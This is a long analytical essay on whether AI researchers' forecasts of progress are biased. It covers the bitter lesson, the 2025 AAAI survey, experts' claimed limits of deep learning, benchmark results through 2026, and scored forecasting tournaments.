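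Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a "central dogma", the belief that the same general methods can solve any new problem given enough training examples. People who believe this have little reason to consult doctors or social workers, except to label data. They may then predict the end of a profession without knowing what its work involves. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the first big markets for machine learning were advertising and recommendations, where mistakes do little harm. Researchers used to those markets may underestimate the work needed to turn a good laboratory result into a safe medical product.

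This argument is based on experience, not a survey, and it somewhat oversimplifies the history. Zhou and colleagues found that the multilayer perceptron, a forerunner of today's deep networks, was the most studied topic in AI in the early 1990s. Neural networks later lost that position, so their supporters were out of fashion for a time but were not ignored the whole time. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that some people consider the lack of interest in the 1980s and 1990s a prudent response to the evidence then available.

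They also concede that deep learning is unusually general and that its researchers have proved sceptics wrong. The essay's remark that it works well in "a limited set of domains and tasks" is badly out of date, given how many kinds of task a single LLM can now do. The warning about predicting people's lives has held up better, since success at writing programs is no evidence that a model can predict who will lose a job. The essay explains overconfidence about uses and professions better than it explains forecasts of capability, on which the outsiders' optimism was partly right.

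### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the strongest reason to think that evidence led researchers to concentrate on deep learning. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge.

Rich Sutton gives four cases in which methods based on search or learning did better than methods built on human knowledge. In chess, researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search defeated Kasparov in 1997. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that used search and learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models won a competition in the 1970s against systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal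 tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed ways of detecting edges and shapes.

Sutton's explanation is that computing power seems almost fixed over the few years a research project lasts, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a program. Over a longer period, computing becomes vastly cheaper, and methods that can use the extra power overtake those that can't. The built-in knowledge may even get in the way by making the program more complicated. The failure of expert systems fits this pattern.

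Anyone persuaded by these cases could know symbolic AI thoroughly and still choose to work on neural networks. Research would then be narrow because researchers had learned from the field's failures.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Sutton's examples come from areas where it is clear what counts as a right answer. They contrast these with car financing, where one team of data scientists struggled even to define what their model should predict, a problem that more computing power doesn't solve. A reader commented on the essay that language is far less tidy than chess, and the success of LLMs since then strengthens this objection. Sutton also chose his cases after seeing which methods won, and he left out projects that used enormous computing power and failed. He doesn't say when "the long run" ends, so a hand-built method could never be declared the winner.

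People also sometimes claim more for Sutton's bitter lesson than it supports. Sutton names two methods that keep improving with more computation, learning and search, and search is one of the oldest methods in symbolic AI. His argument favours general methods over hand-built knowledge, but it doesn't favour LLMs over other general methods, including ones that nobody has yet had the hardware to try.

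### Ignorance, evidence or incentives

Klinger and colleagues describe how a field could settle on one method even if researchers know about the alternatives and the method hasn't beaten them in a fair comparison. Deep learning needed fast parallel computation, and graphics chips developed for video games happened to provide it. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this a "hardware lottery". Early success attracted money, which paid for more data, chips and software suited to neural networks, and these made further success easier. A rival method would now have to compete without any of that support.

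Researchers can also follow incentives against their own judgement. Someone who believes a neglected method deserves more attention may still work on LLMs, because that is where the jobs and citations are, while the benefits of continuing work on an alternative go mostly to other people. Such a researcher adds to the concentration but may be sceptical about LLMs. However, the OECD essay includes the concession that concentration might simply make research more efficient by keeping people out of dead ends, and Klinger and colleagues admit that some variety may only reflect inertia or a lack of skills.

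Funders could help to separate these interpretations by giving a few neglected methods the computing power and engineering help that deep learning receives, and choosing the test problems in advance. If deep learning still did best on nearly all of them, the concentration would look like a sound response to evidence, but if the neglected methods caught up, deep learning's lead would owe more to its head start. A fair test might cost billions of dollars, though, and a method can need decades of small improvements before more money helps.

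Many researchers worked on symbolic or statistical methods before 2012 and then moved to deep learning. A survey could use career histories to compare their forecasts with those of colleagues of the same age and seniority who have only used neural networks. Any gap would need to be interpreted carefully, because the people who switched may have been the ones whom deep learning impressed most.

The paper counts and course outlines contain no data on what people expect of AI, so they can't show that narrow exposure causes optimism. Even a close match in timing would be weak evidence. Between 2022 and 2024, the dates that AI Impacts' respondents gave for human-level AI moved much earlier while papers on LLMs multiplied. Working on LLMs may have made researchers more optimistic, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could have caused both changes by itself.

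## The 2025 AAAI survey of AI researchers

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Many AAAI researchers work on planning, logic and other methods older than deep learning, so they are probably familiar with more paradigms than most people in the field. The narrow-knowledge explanation predicts such doubts. But the survey had no comparison group of people who knew only deep learning, and some limits that experts once saw in deep learning have since disappeared.

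### Who took part

The survey was part of a study of the future of AI research. Twenty-four experienced researchers carried out the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people responded to the survey. About 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research group, and about 20% were students. Just over half were in North America.

AAAI invited its whole community to take part, and the report's introduction gives no response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed their survey to 99,516 randomly chosen people who had written AI papers, but only 7.6% of them started it. People with strong opinions may therefore be over-represented in both surveys.

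AAAI's respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about, and they tended to choose topics close to their own work.

| Topic | Share of the 475 who answered | Approximate number | Share of these who called the topic relevant to their research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 55% | 260 | 79% |
| Public perception of AI | 36% | 170 | 72% |
| AI with a physical body | 31% | 150 | 74% |

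The results on each topic therefore come mainly from people with a professional interest in it. For example, someone who thinks talk of hype is a distraction had little reason to answer the questions about how AI is perceived.

### Doubts about scaling

The survey's best-known result, as O'Donovan and colleagues quote it, is the judgement that "scaling up current AI approaches" is "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Some news coverage changed the meaning. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed "current AI approaches" to language models. Gizmodo's headline, *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, changed the meaning more, because a researcher can doubt that scaling will be enough and still think that today's methods will be part of an AGI.

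Press reports also treated the 76% as a share of everyone who took part. If between 31% and 55% of respondents answered the questions about AGI, the same range as for the three topics in the table, the 76% represents between about 110 and 200 people.

Nobody can score these answers because "unlikely" doesn't specify a probability. If everyone in the 76% meant a 25% chance and everyone else meant 70%, the group's average would be 36% (0.76 × 25 + 0.24 × 70), a substantial chance for an event that most of the group called unlikely.

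The result also concerns how AGI might be reached rather than when. Hassabis, for example, thinks a big idea may still be missing but expects AGI within a few years. Someone can also doubt scaling and still believe that AGI is inevitable, a belief held by about half of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. The AAAI panel saw no intrinsic obstacle to building robots that perform as well as people. According to The Decoder, 70% of AAAI's respondents opposed halting AGI research until safety mechanisms are in place.

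In Field's survey, which drew mainly on authors from a machine-learning conference, academics also tended to doubt that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI. The questions and samples differ, so we can't compare the two results exactly. But if doubt is common even among academics who publish on machine learning, knowledge of other paradigms may not explain AAAI members' doubts.

### How symbolic does reasoning have to be?

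AAAI asked what share of symbolic techniques, at a minimum, an AI system would need to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 38.2% said 25% or less, 37% said around 50%, and 24.8% said 75% or more. Altogether, 61.8% said at least half, but their support for these older methods looks weaker because most of them chose the middle of the scale, which is also a natural choice for someone with no firm opinion.

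The meaning of "half symbolic" is also unclear. An LLM might solve a puzzle by writing a short program, running it and reporting the answer. The program manipulates symbols by fixed rules, but a neural network wrote it. This system is almost entirely neural if judged by computing power, but it may be mostly symbolic if judged by which part worked out the answer. Two respondents who agreed completely about how to build such a system could therefore have given very different percentages.

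Respondents put less weight on formal methods when AAAI asked what a process must have to count as reasoning. While 77.5% chose the ability to incorporate knowledge, only 37.4% chose guaranteed correctness and 23.7% the use of a formal system and solver. The panel took this as a reason to explain the success of formal reasoning better. That may be good advice, but one would expect it from a chapter mainly about reasoning with guarantees.

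Specialists in older methods stand to gain if deep learning is not enough, because their skills will remain valuable and funders will have a reason to support their work. People on the other side have at least as much to gain. Fortune (2025) contrasted the AAAI result with forecasts of early AGI by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and pointed out that such predictions help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware. These interests are a reason to examine everyone's arguments closely, but they aren't evidence of who is right.

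Experience may matter as well as interest. The AAAI panel says that the "winters" after earlier booms taught the AI community to be careful and avoid speculating about the future. A researcher who saw funding disappear in the late 1980s may be cautious for that reason, whatever methods they know. Older researchers are also more likely to have worked with several paradigms, so this caution would produce the same pattern that the narrow-knowledge explanation predicts.

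### Perception and reality

In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter that Rodney Brooks chaired for the AAAI report, 79% of respondents disagreed with the statement that the current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality of AI research and development. The chapter interprets this as a belief that people overrate AI, but anyone who thinks the public underrates AI should also have disagreed with the statement.

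The chapter's interpretation is probably right for most respondents. The chapter was about how to challenge exaggerated claims, and 74% said that hype drives the direction of AI research. But the question behind the second figure, "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", presupposes that a mismatch exists and that it does harm, so it is a poor way to find out how many people believe either.

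The respondents may also have been thinking of different groups' perceptions. Most Americans expect less progress than experts do, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, so a general belief that AI is about to surpass people can't be the only problem. Journalists and investors may be more excitable. The chapter gives the example of social scientists who looked for new occupations for truck drivers because of predictions about self-driving trucks. Those predictions turned out to be far too early about adoption, but not necessarily about capability.

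When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, 10% of those who rejected the idea that AGI is inevitable named hype, compared with 2% of those who accepted it. Hype was also a more common answer among researchers in companies (7%) than among those in universities and public research organisations (4%), even though companies may profit from high expectations.

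Of the AAAI survey's respondents on perception, 87% wanted an initiative to educate the public, including the press and venture capitalists, about the diversity of AI techniques. This is the survey result most closely related to the idea that optimists know only one kind of AI. It shows that these researchers think the public has too narrow a picture of AI, but the survey provides no evidence that a broader one would change anybody's forecasts. Someone who learns about planning and logic might conclude that LLMs have rivals, or that combining LLMs with these methods could make them even more capable.

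### The limits that experts saw in 2019

The AAAI percentages don't explain why people doubt deep learning. Carla Zoe Cremer, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had investigated the reasons by interviewing 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 about what might prevent deep learning from leading to HLMI. Her definition of HLMI was less demanding than AI Impacts', because the machine only had to match average adults on tests of the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks, regardless of cost. Fifteen of the experts worked in machine learning or computer science, and most of the others were philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists or mathematicians.

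Cremer chose people who would offer a variety of arguments, so the number on each side doesn't show how common their views were. They all thought deep learning was useful. Together they named 40 limitations, though some overlapped. The optimists expected more data and computing power to produce new skills, such as reasoning and planning. The pessimists thought that essential insights were missing, and one said the belief that progress would continue was like a religion.

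Five open scientific questions accounted for much of the disagreement:

- whether neural networks form abstract concepts
- whether they can generalise well enough to situations unlike those they trained on
- whether they can build causal models, which represent what causes what
- whether long-term planning will emerge if the training environment is complex enough
- whether a system has to learn by intervening in a complex, real environment, and whether deep learning can support this

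The same doubts appear in AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, which lists causal models and compositionality (the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways). It also lists the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's arguments that intelligence relies on innate knowledge that current techniques can't supply, and that reaching human level would take more data than anyone could collect.

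Cremer's interviews took place before mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, the first LLM to show a wide range of skills. The table gives a rough judgement of how some of the claimed limits look now.

| Claimed limit | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Building and analysing sentences by grammatical rules | Overcome for practical purposes: LLMs do this routinely |
| Reasoning in several steps | Largely overcome on tests with checkable answers, less reliable elsewhere |
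| Writing the discussion section of a scientific paper | Partly overcome: LLMs write fluent ones but may draw the wrong conclusions |
| Long-term planning | Partly overcome: AI agents complete some software tasks that would take a person hours |
| Abstraction and generalisation | Disputed: test scores have risen sharply, but the tests cover few kinds of situation |
| Causal models | Disputed: LLMs answer many causal questions, but they may rely on patterns in text |
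| Learning from little data | Not overcome: LLMs train on far more text than anyone could read |
| Resisting adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to mislead a model | Not overcome |

The pessimists were most clearly wrong about grammar. If deep learning had been unable to handle sentence structure, as they claimed, chatbots would not work. One optimist had suggested training networks on program code from GitHub. Developers did so, and programming became one of the main uses of LLMs. The same person expected this kind of progress to lead to superintelligence, which has not happened so far.

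Sceptics still list planning and causal reasoning among AI's limits. According to The Decoder, the 2025 AAAI study found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, had significant gaps in causal reasoning, could not learn continuously and lacked episodic memory (the memory of particular past events). Optimists can point to the limits AI has already overcome and expect it to overcome the rest, but pessimists can reply that the easier problems were solved first, which is the point of the first-step fallacy. We can't tell from the list alone who is right, because nobody recorded in advance which limits were expected to be the hardest to overcome.

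Experts can be surprised by success as well as failure. Developers now guide the behaviour of leading AI systems partly with plain English instructions, such as to choose the response most like what a peaceful, ethical and wise person would say. The AAAI panel writes that even five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea.

### A better way to ask about limits

Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a method that would make doubts of this kind easier to check. They argue that asking machine-learning researchers for the milestones on the way to HLMI doesn't draw on their expertise, because they know much more about the shortcomings of the methods they use every day. The same objection applies to AAAI's question about scaling and AGI.

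In their method, experts first name limitations, which the organisers turn into milestones. Another group then draws a causal graph, with an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first would allow progress on the second. Milestones that support many others are called "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Suppose experts think that learning from little data would help with household robots, rare diseases and minority languages, while better image recognition would help only with robots. Learning from little data would then have three arrows leading from it and image recognition one, so a breakthrough in the former would be a more important warning of rapid progress.

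The graph is only as good as the experts' judgement about what depends on what. In 2019 many people might have drawn an arrow from causal models to scientific reasoning, assuming that a system needs causal models to reason scientifically. LLMs may have become useful in science without anyone agreeing that they have causal models. But a graph drawn in advance would at least reveal such a mistake, unlike a general statement that something is missing.

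### Test results since the survey

Two demanding tests have come out since AAAI published its results, and AI systems have improved on both much faster than a deep sceptic would expect. FrontierMath Tier 4, run by the research institute Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of interactive environments in which the player has to work out what to do. People can solve all of them.

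| Date | Test | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Best at launch | about 5% | Original 50 problems |
| September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected set of 43 problems |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Best at launch, as revised in April |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Verified by the foundation |
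| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Harness with OpenAI's context-management features |

The mathematics scores are from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), and the ARC-AGI-3 scores are from the ARC Prize Foundation's reports. The two mathematics scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answers, a perfect solver would still have scored 58%, far above the 5% the best system scored.

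The two September scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model on the same day. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages the information the model receives and keeps. The foundation considers the standard harness the fair way to compare companies' models, so 62.7% is the better measure of progress. Even so, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months.

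These results are strong evidence against the claims that neural networks could not do research-level mathematics with definite answers or could not learn to act in an unfamiliar environment. They are weaker evidence against the view of the 76%, most of whom may never have claimed anything so specific.

### Do these systems count as "scaling current approaches"?

The leading systems of 2026 differ from the original ChatGPT in more than size. Developers also train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and an algorithm makes the approaches that succeeded more likely. The models use more computing power on each answer, and many can search the web or run programs.

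A sceptic might say that these additions prove the 76% right, because adding text and parameters alone was not enough and reinforcement learning was the missing idea. Each success since 2025 would then support the sceptic's view. An optimist would answer that reinforcement learning was already a current approach when AAAI published the survey. AlphaGo used it in 2016, in September 2024 OpenAI released a model that "thinks" before answering, and the AAAI panel itself cites a January 2025 paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning.

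The optimist has the better argument about reinforcement learning. A reasonable rule would count a system as scaled-up current AI if its improvement comes from applying more computing power, data or parameters to methods published by March 2025. Language models with reinforcement learning could then qualify. A harness with new ways of managing memory is harder to classify, and one made a difference of 37 points on ARC-AGI-3.

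Outsiders can't apply even this rule with confidence, because the leading companies publish little about how they train their models. GPT-6 Astra's score might come mostly from scale or partly from ideas that OpenAI hasn't published. If unpublished ideas were responsible, the doubters would have been right that scaling wasn't enough, but progress would have been just as fast, which matters more for predicting the pace of AI.

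Tool use also complicates the result about symbolic techniques. A model that runs programs or checks its proofs with other software relies on symbolic methods, so the 61.8% of respondents could fairly say that its success partly supports their view. But few of them probably pictured a system in which a neural network decides when to use the symbolic tools and writes most of the code for those tools. This outcome is also consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson.

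### Why high scores don't settle the argument about AGI

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra has saturated ARC-AGI-3, meaning the test is now too easy to measure further progress. The ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. A low score on a test that ordinary people can pass is good evidence that a system lacks some human ability, but a high score is weaker evidence that it has the ability, because programs can succeed by using shortcuts, as Mitchell noted about reading tests.

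The tests also resemble only part of human work. A mathematics problem has a definite answer, and a player in an ARC-AGI-3 environment eventually learns whether an attempt has succeeded. But someone who manages a hospital ward has to act without clear feedback, remember what happened last month and learn from it. These are close to the abilities that the AAAI panel found missing from AI systems. No score on the two tests could show that a system meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation.

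Companies also have a reason to work on famous tests, so progress on them can be faster than elsewhere. This is a reasonable explanation for some of the gains, but it doesn't justify dismissing every success. A sceptic whom no result could persuade offers no evidence about what AI will do next, and neither does an optimist who calls every failure temporary.

One remedy proposed in the AAAI survey's perception questions was a public record of predictions about AI's future capabilities, which the community would regularly check for accuracy. The published total in favour is 59%, but the separate figures for "agree" (40%) and "strongly agree" (29%) add up to 69%. On either figure, the proposal was less popular than educating the public or fact-checking other people's claims about AI, which 78% supported.

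## Forecasts of AI progress that have been scored

Some forecasting organisations already keep scored records like the one many AAAI respondents wanted. In a large tournament that began in 2022, experts and superforecasters both underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, a mostly junior group came much closer on test scores but expected only about half the revenue that AI companies reached. Neither result supports the view that people usually expect too much of AI, although the forecasts covered only about one to three years.

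### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on these subjects. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about dates as late as 2100. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 were known.

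Participants first made forecasts alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions online in separate groups. The organisers later merged the groups, and everyone could debate and revise their forecasts again. The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to similar answers, but they still disagreed at the end, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

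Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is so slow that forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to award prizes. The organisers therefore gave prizes for accuracy on questions with early answers, for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts, and for good guesses about what other participants would predict.

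A prize for guessing other people's forecasts can encourage accuracy if participants expect the others to be well informed and honest, but it can also discourage dissent. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance, but expects the group's median to be 1%, has a reason to write 1%. The results for the 38 questions don't have this weakness, because the institute compared those forecasts with what happened.

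Four of the outcomes concerned AI's ability to solve problems. Three involved benchmarks. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems achieved this in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

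| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The percentages in the first three rows are presumably the chances forecasters gave of AI scoring at least as high as it did, since nobody would give 25% to one exact score. A calibrated forecaster guesses too low about as often as too high, so over many unrelated questions these percentages should average about 50%. Both groups were well below 50%, and the superforecasters were much further below it.

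The result for QuALITY was close to the middle of the experts' range, so their forecast was hardly a mistake. Their forecast for the olympiad was worse, but they thought a gold medal was nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did.

### How much the misses prove

The three probabilities can be multiplied together only if the test results were independent. In that case, someone with the superforecasters' views would have given all three results a joint chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201, or about 0.13%. Such an unlikely outcome would be strong evidence that the forecasts were badly wrong from the start.

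But the results were not independent, because the same LLMs take all three tests. If the results were instead as closely linked as the forecasts allow, AI would reach the other two scores whenever it reached the MMLU score. The chance of all three would then be 7.2%, the same as the chance of reaching the MMLU score. This is the highest it could be, because all three can't happen more often than the least likely one.

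| Joint probability of the outcomes | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Three tests, if independent | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Three tests, highest possible | 7.2% | 21.4% |
| Three tests and the olympiad, if independent | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| Three tests and the olympiad, highest possible | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Moderate dependence between tests is enough to bring the chance of passing all of them close to its upper limit. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three tests a 10% chance because they see a 10% chance that LLMs improve very fast. If that happens, AI has an 82% chance of passing each test, and if it doesn't, a 2% chance. The chance of passing any one test is then 10% (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02). The chance of passing all three is about 5.5%, compared with 0.1% if the tests were independent.

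The three misses are therefore closer to one surprise than to three. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect about one surprise at the 7% level across 14 unrelated subjects. The results show that the superforecasters underestimated LLMs between 2022 and 2025, but they are weak evidence that these forecasters are badly calibrated in general or will underestimate AI again.

The olympiad result strengthens the case a little, since even if the four outcomes were as dependent on each other as possible, the superforecasters' estimates gave only a 2.3% chance of all four happening. The result came after most of the progress that made the other scores possible. Forecasters who had seen that progress could have raised their estimates, but the tournament stopped accepting changes in October 2022.

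### Earlier forecasts of test scores

Forecasters had also underestimated AI's test scores before this tournament. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, and the true scores were near the upper end of what they had thought possible. The superforecasters, who worked through the forecasting company Hypermind, missed by the widest margins. Steinhardt's predictions and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, were the best calibrated.

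By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress. This suggests that knowledge of the methods helped people learn from the first year's mistakes. If familiarity with deep learning led only to exaggerated hopes, we would expect the opposite. But Steinhardt's questions overlapped with the tournament's in subject and date, so both sets of results partly reflect how much LLMs surprised forecasters.

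Open Philanthropy scored a broader set of questions, from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, and found no general tendency to expect too much or too little. For each question, it worked out where the true value fell in the distribution that Metaculus had predicted. If forecasts are unbiased and calibrated, the true value is equally likely to fall in any tenth of that distribution. The results were consistent with this, though a test on a small number of questions could easily miss a moderate bias.

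Forecasters sometimes expected far too much progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that when the true value was below the median forecast, it was more often in the bottom 10% of the predicted distribution than between 10% and 50%. With calibrated forecasts, it would have been between 10% and 50% four times as often as in the bottom 10%. The forecasters were overconfident, meaning their predicted ranges were too narrow, at least when progress was slower than they expected.

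### Accuracy on other subjects

Across all 38 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to rule out chance. Experts were clearly more accurate on questions about AI tests, so superforecasters must have been more accurate on some other questions, as they were on climate technology.

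| Climate technology in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured from the air | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Experts expected more technical progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The experts may have understood something about AI that the superforecasters missed. The climate results suggest another explanation, that people who study a technology tend to be optimistic about it and AI happened to progress quickly. A selection effect like the one suspected in AGI research could produce this optimism. Four AI outcomes and two climate outcomes are too few to decide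 between these explanations.

The institute also scored a sample of educated members of the public. They did much worse than people with either subject knowledge or forecasting skill, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But this score covers nuclear weapons, energy and the other subjects as well as AI, so it doesn't show how the public did on AI alone.

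Individual participants, however, failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. Both did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly. Assuming no change would have worked very badly for the AI tests, where scores rose by more than participants expected. A method, and perhaps a person, can therefore have a good overall record and still fail on the fastest-moving subject.

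Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It was probably more accurate than assuming no change, although the evidence is weak, but it was not more accurate than assuming the trend would continue. Errors on either side of the truth partly cancel out in a median, but if everyone underestimates AI progress, the median will too.

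### Accuracy and beliefs about the long term

The tournament's organisers also wanted to know whether people who forecast the near future well have different views on long-term risk. If the most accurate participants had agreed on how dangerous AI is, others might have had reason to follow them. Experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

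The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on risks by 2100. Correlations between participants' accuracy and their forecasts of long-term risks were all near zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither those who gave higher estimates of risk nor those who gave lower ones can claim a better record.

Short-term accuracy may still help in judging long-term views. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and a participant's score depended heavily on figures in other fields that change slowly, such as the price of hydrogen. Skill at predicting those figures may have little to do with skill at judging the dangers of AI.

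Superforecasters have also shown their skill only over short periods. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A forecast for 2100 concerns a date about 90 times as far away as 300 days.

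More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If Bostrom does so, the result will favour the experts' view by nine to one, because they gave it nine times the probability. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence, as is usually the case when a single event that both groups thought unlikely doesn't happen.

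### Forecasts for 2025 by a mostly junior group

The closest test available of whether newcomers overestimate AI progress is a survey by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to predict how AI would change by the end of the year. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of very fast progress, to analyse the 421 respondents' forecasts.

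Among the respondents, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but 80% of these had five years or less, so only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years' experience (0.73 × 0.20). The others with experience had entered the field around 2020 or later, when deep learning was already dominant. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, whereas the combined forecast in AI Impacts' 2024 survey of researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042.

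If newcomers with early dates for HLMI generally expect too much, their forecasts for 2025 should have been too high. They mostly weren't.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning tasks (1 = expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
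| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |

Some of the survey's starting values include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared while the survey was getting under way. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best score was thought to be 66.3%, but a later correction raised it to 72.6%. The forecast therefore missed by 12.6 points, more than the 7.1-point miss on SWE-bench Verified. OSWorld's tasks also changed during the year, so its scores are hard to compare over time.

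The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, but partly by luck. People who answered before o3 appeared gave a median about 30% below the final score. Those who answered afterwards gave a median about 10% above it, apparently because they were too impressed by o3's jump from 2% to about 24%. These errors would tend to cancel out in the overall median.

Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench for at least two reasons, judging by the few dozen who explained their answers. Some relied on a feeling that the test was hard and didn't look at how fast scores had been rising. Others expected companies to withhold high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous.

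SWE-bench Verified was the only test on which the group clearly expected too much. Many respondents reasoned that companies were working hard to improve their scores and would soon approach the maximum. Epoch AI was puzzled that they hadn't, and doubted that errors in the test were responsible. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A program that always wrote correct code might therefore score only about 84%. The respondents may have overestimated scores more because the test was faulty than because they expected too much of AI.

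### Risks, revenue and public concern

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers in four categories. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, 65% that the rating for model autonomy would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. OpenAI made all three changes. It dropped the fourth category, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could score that forecast.

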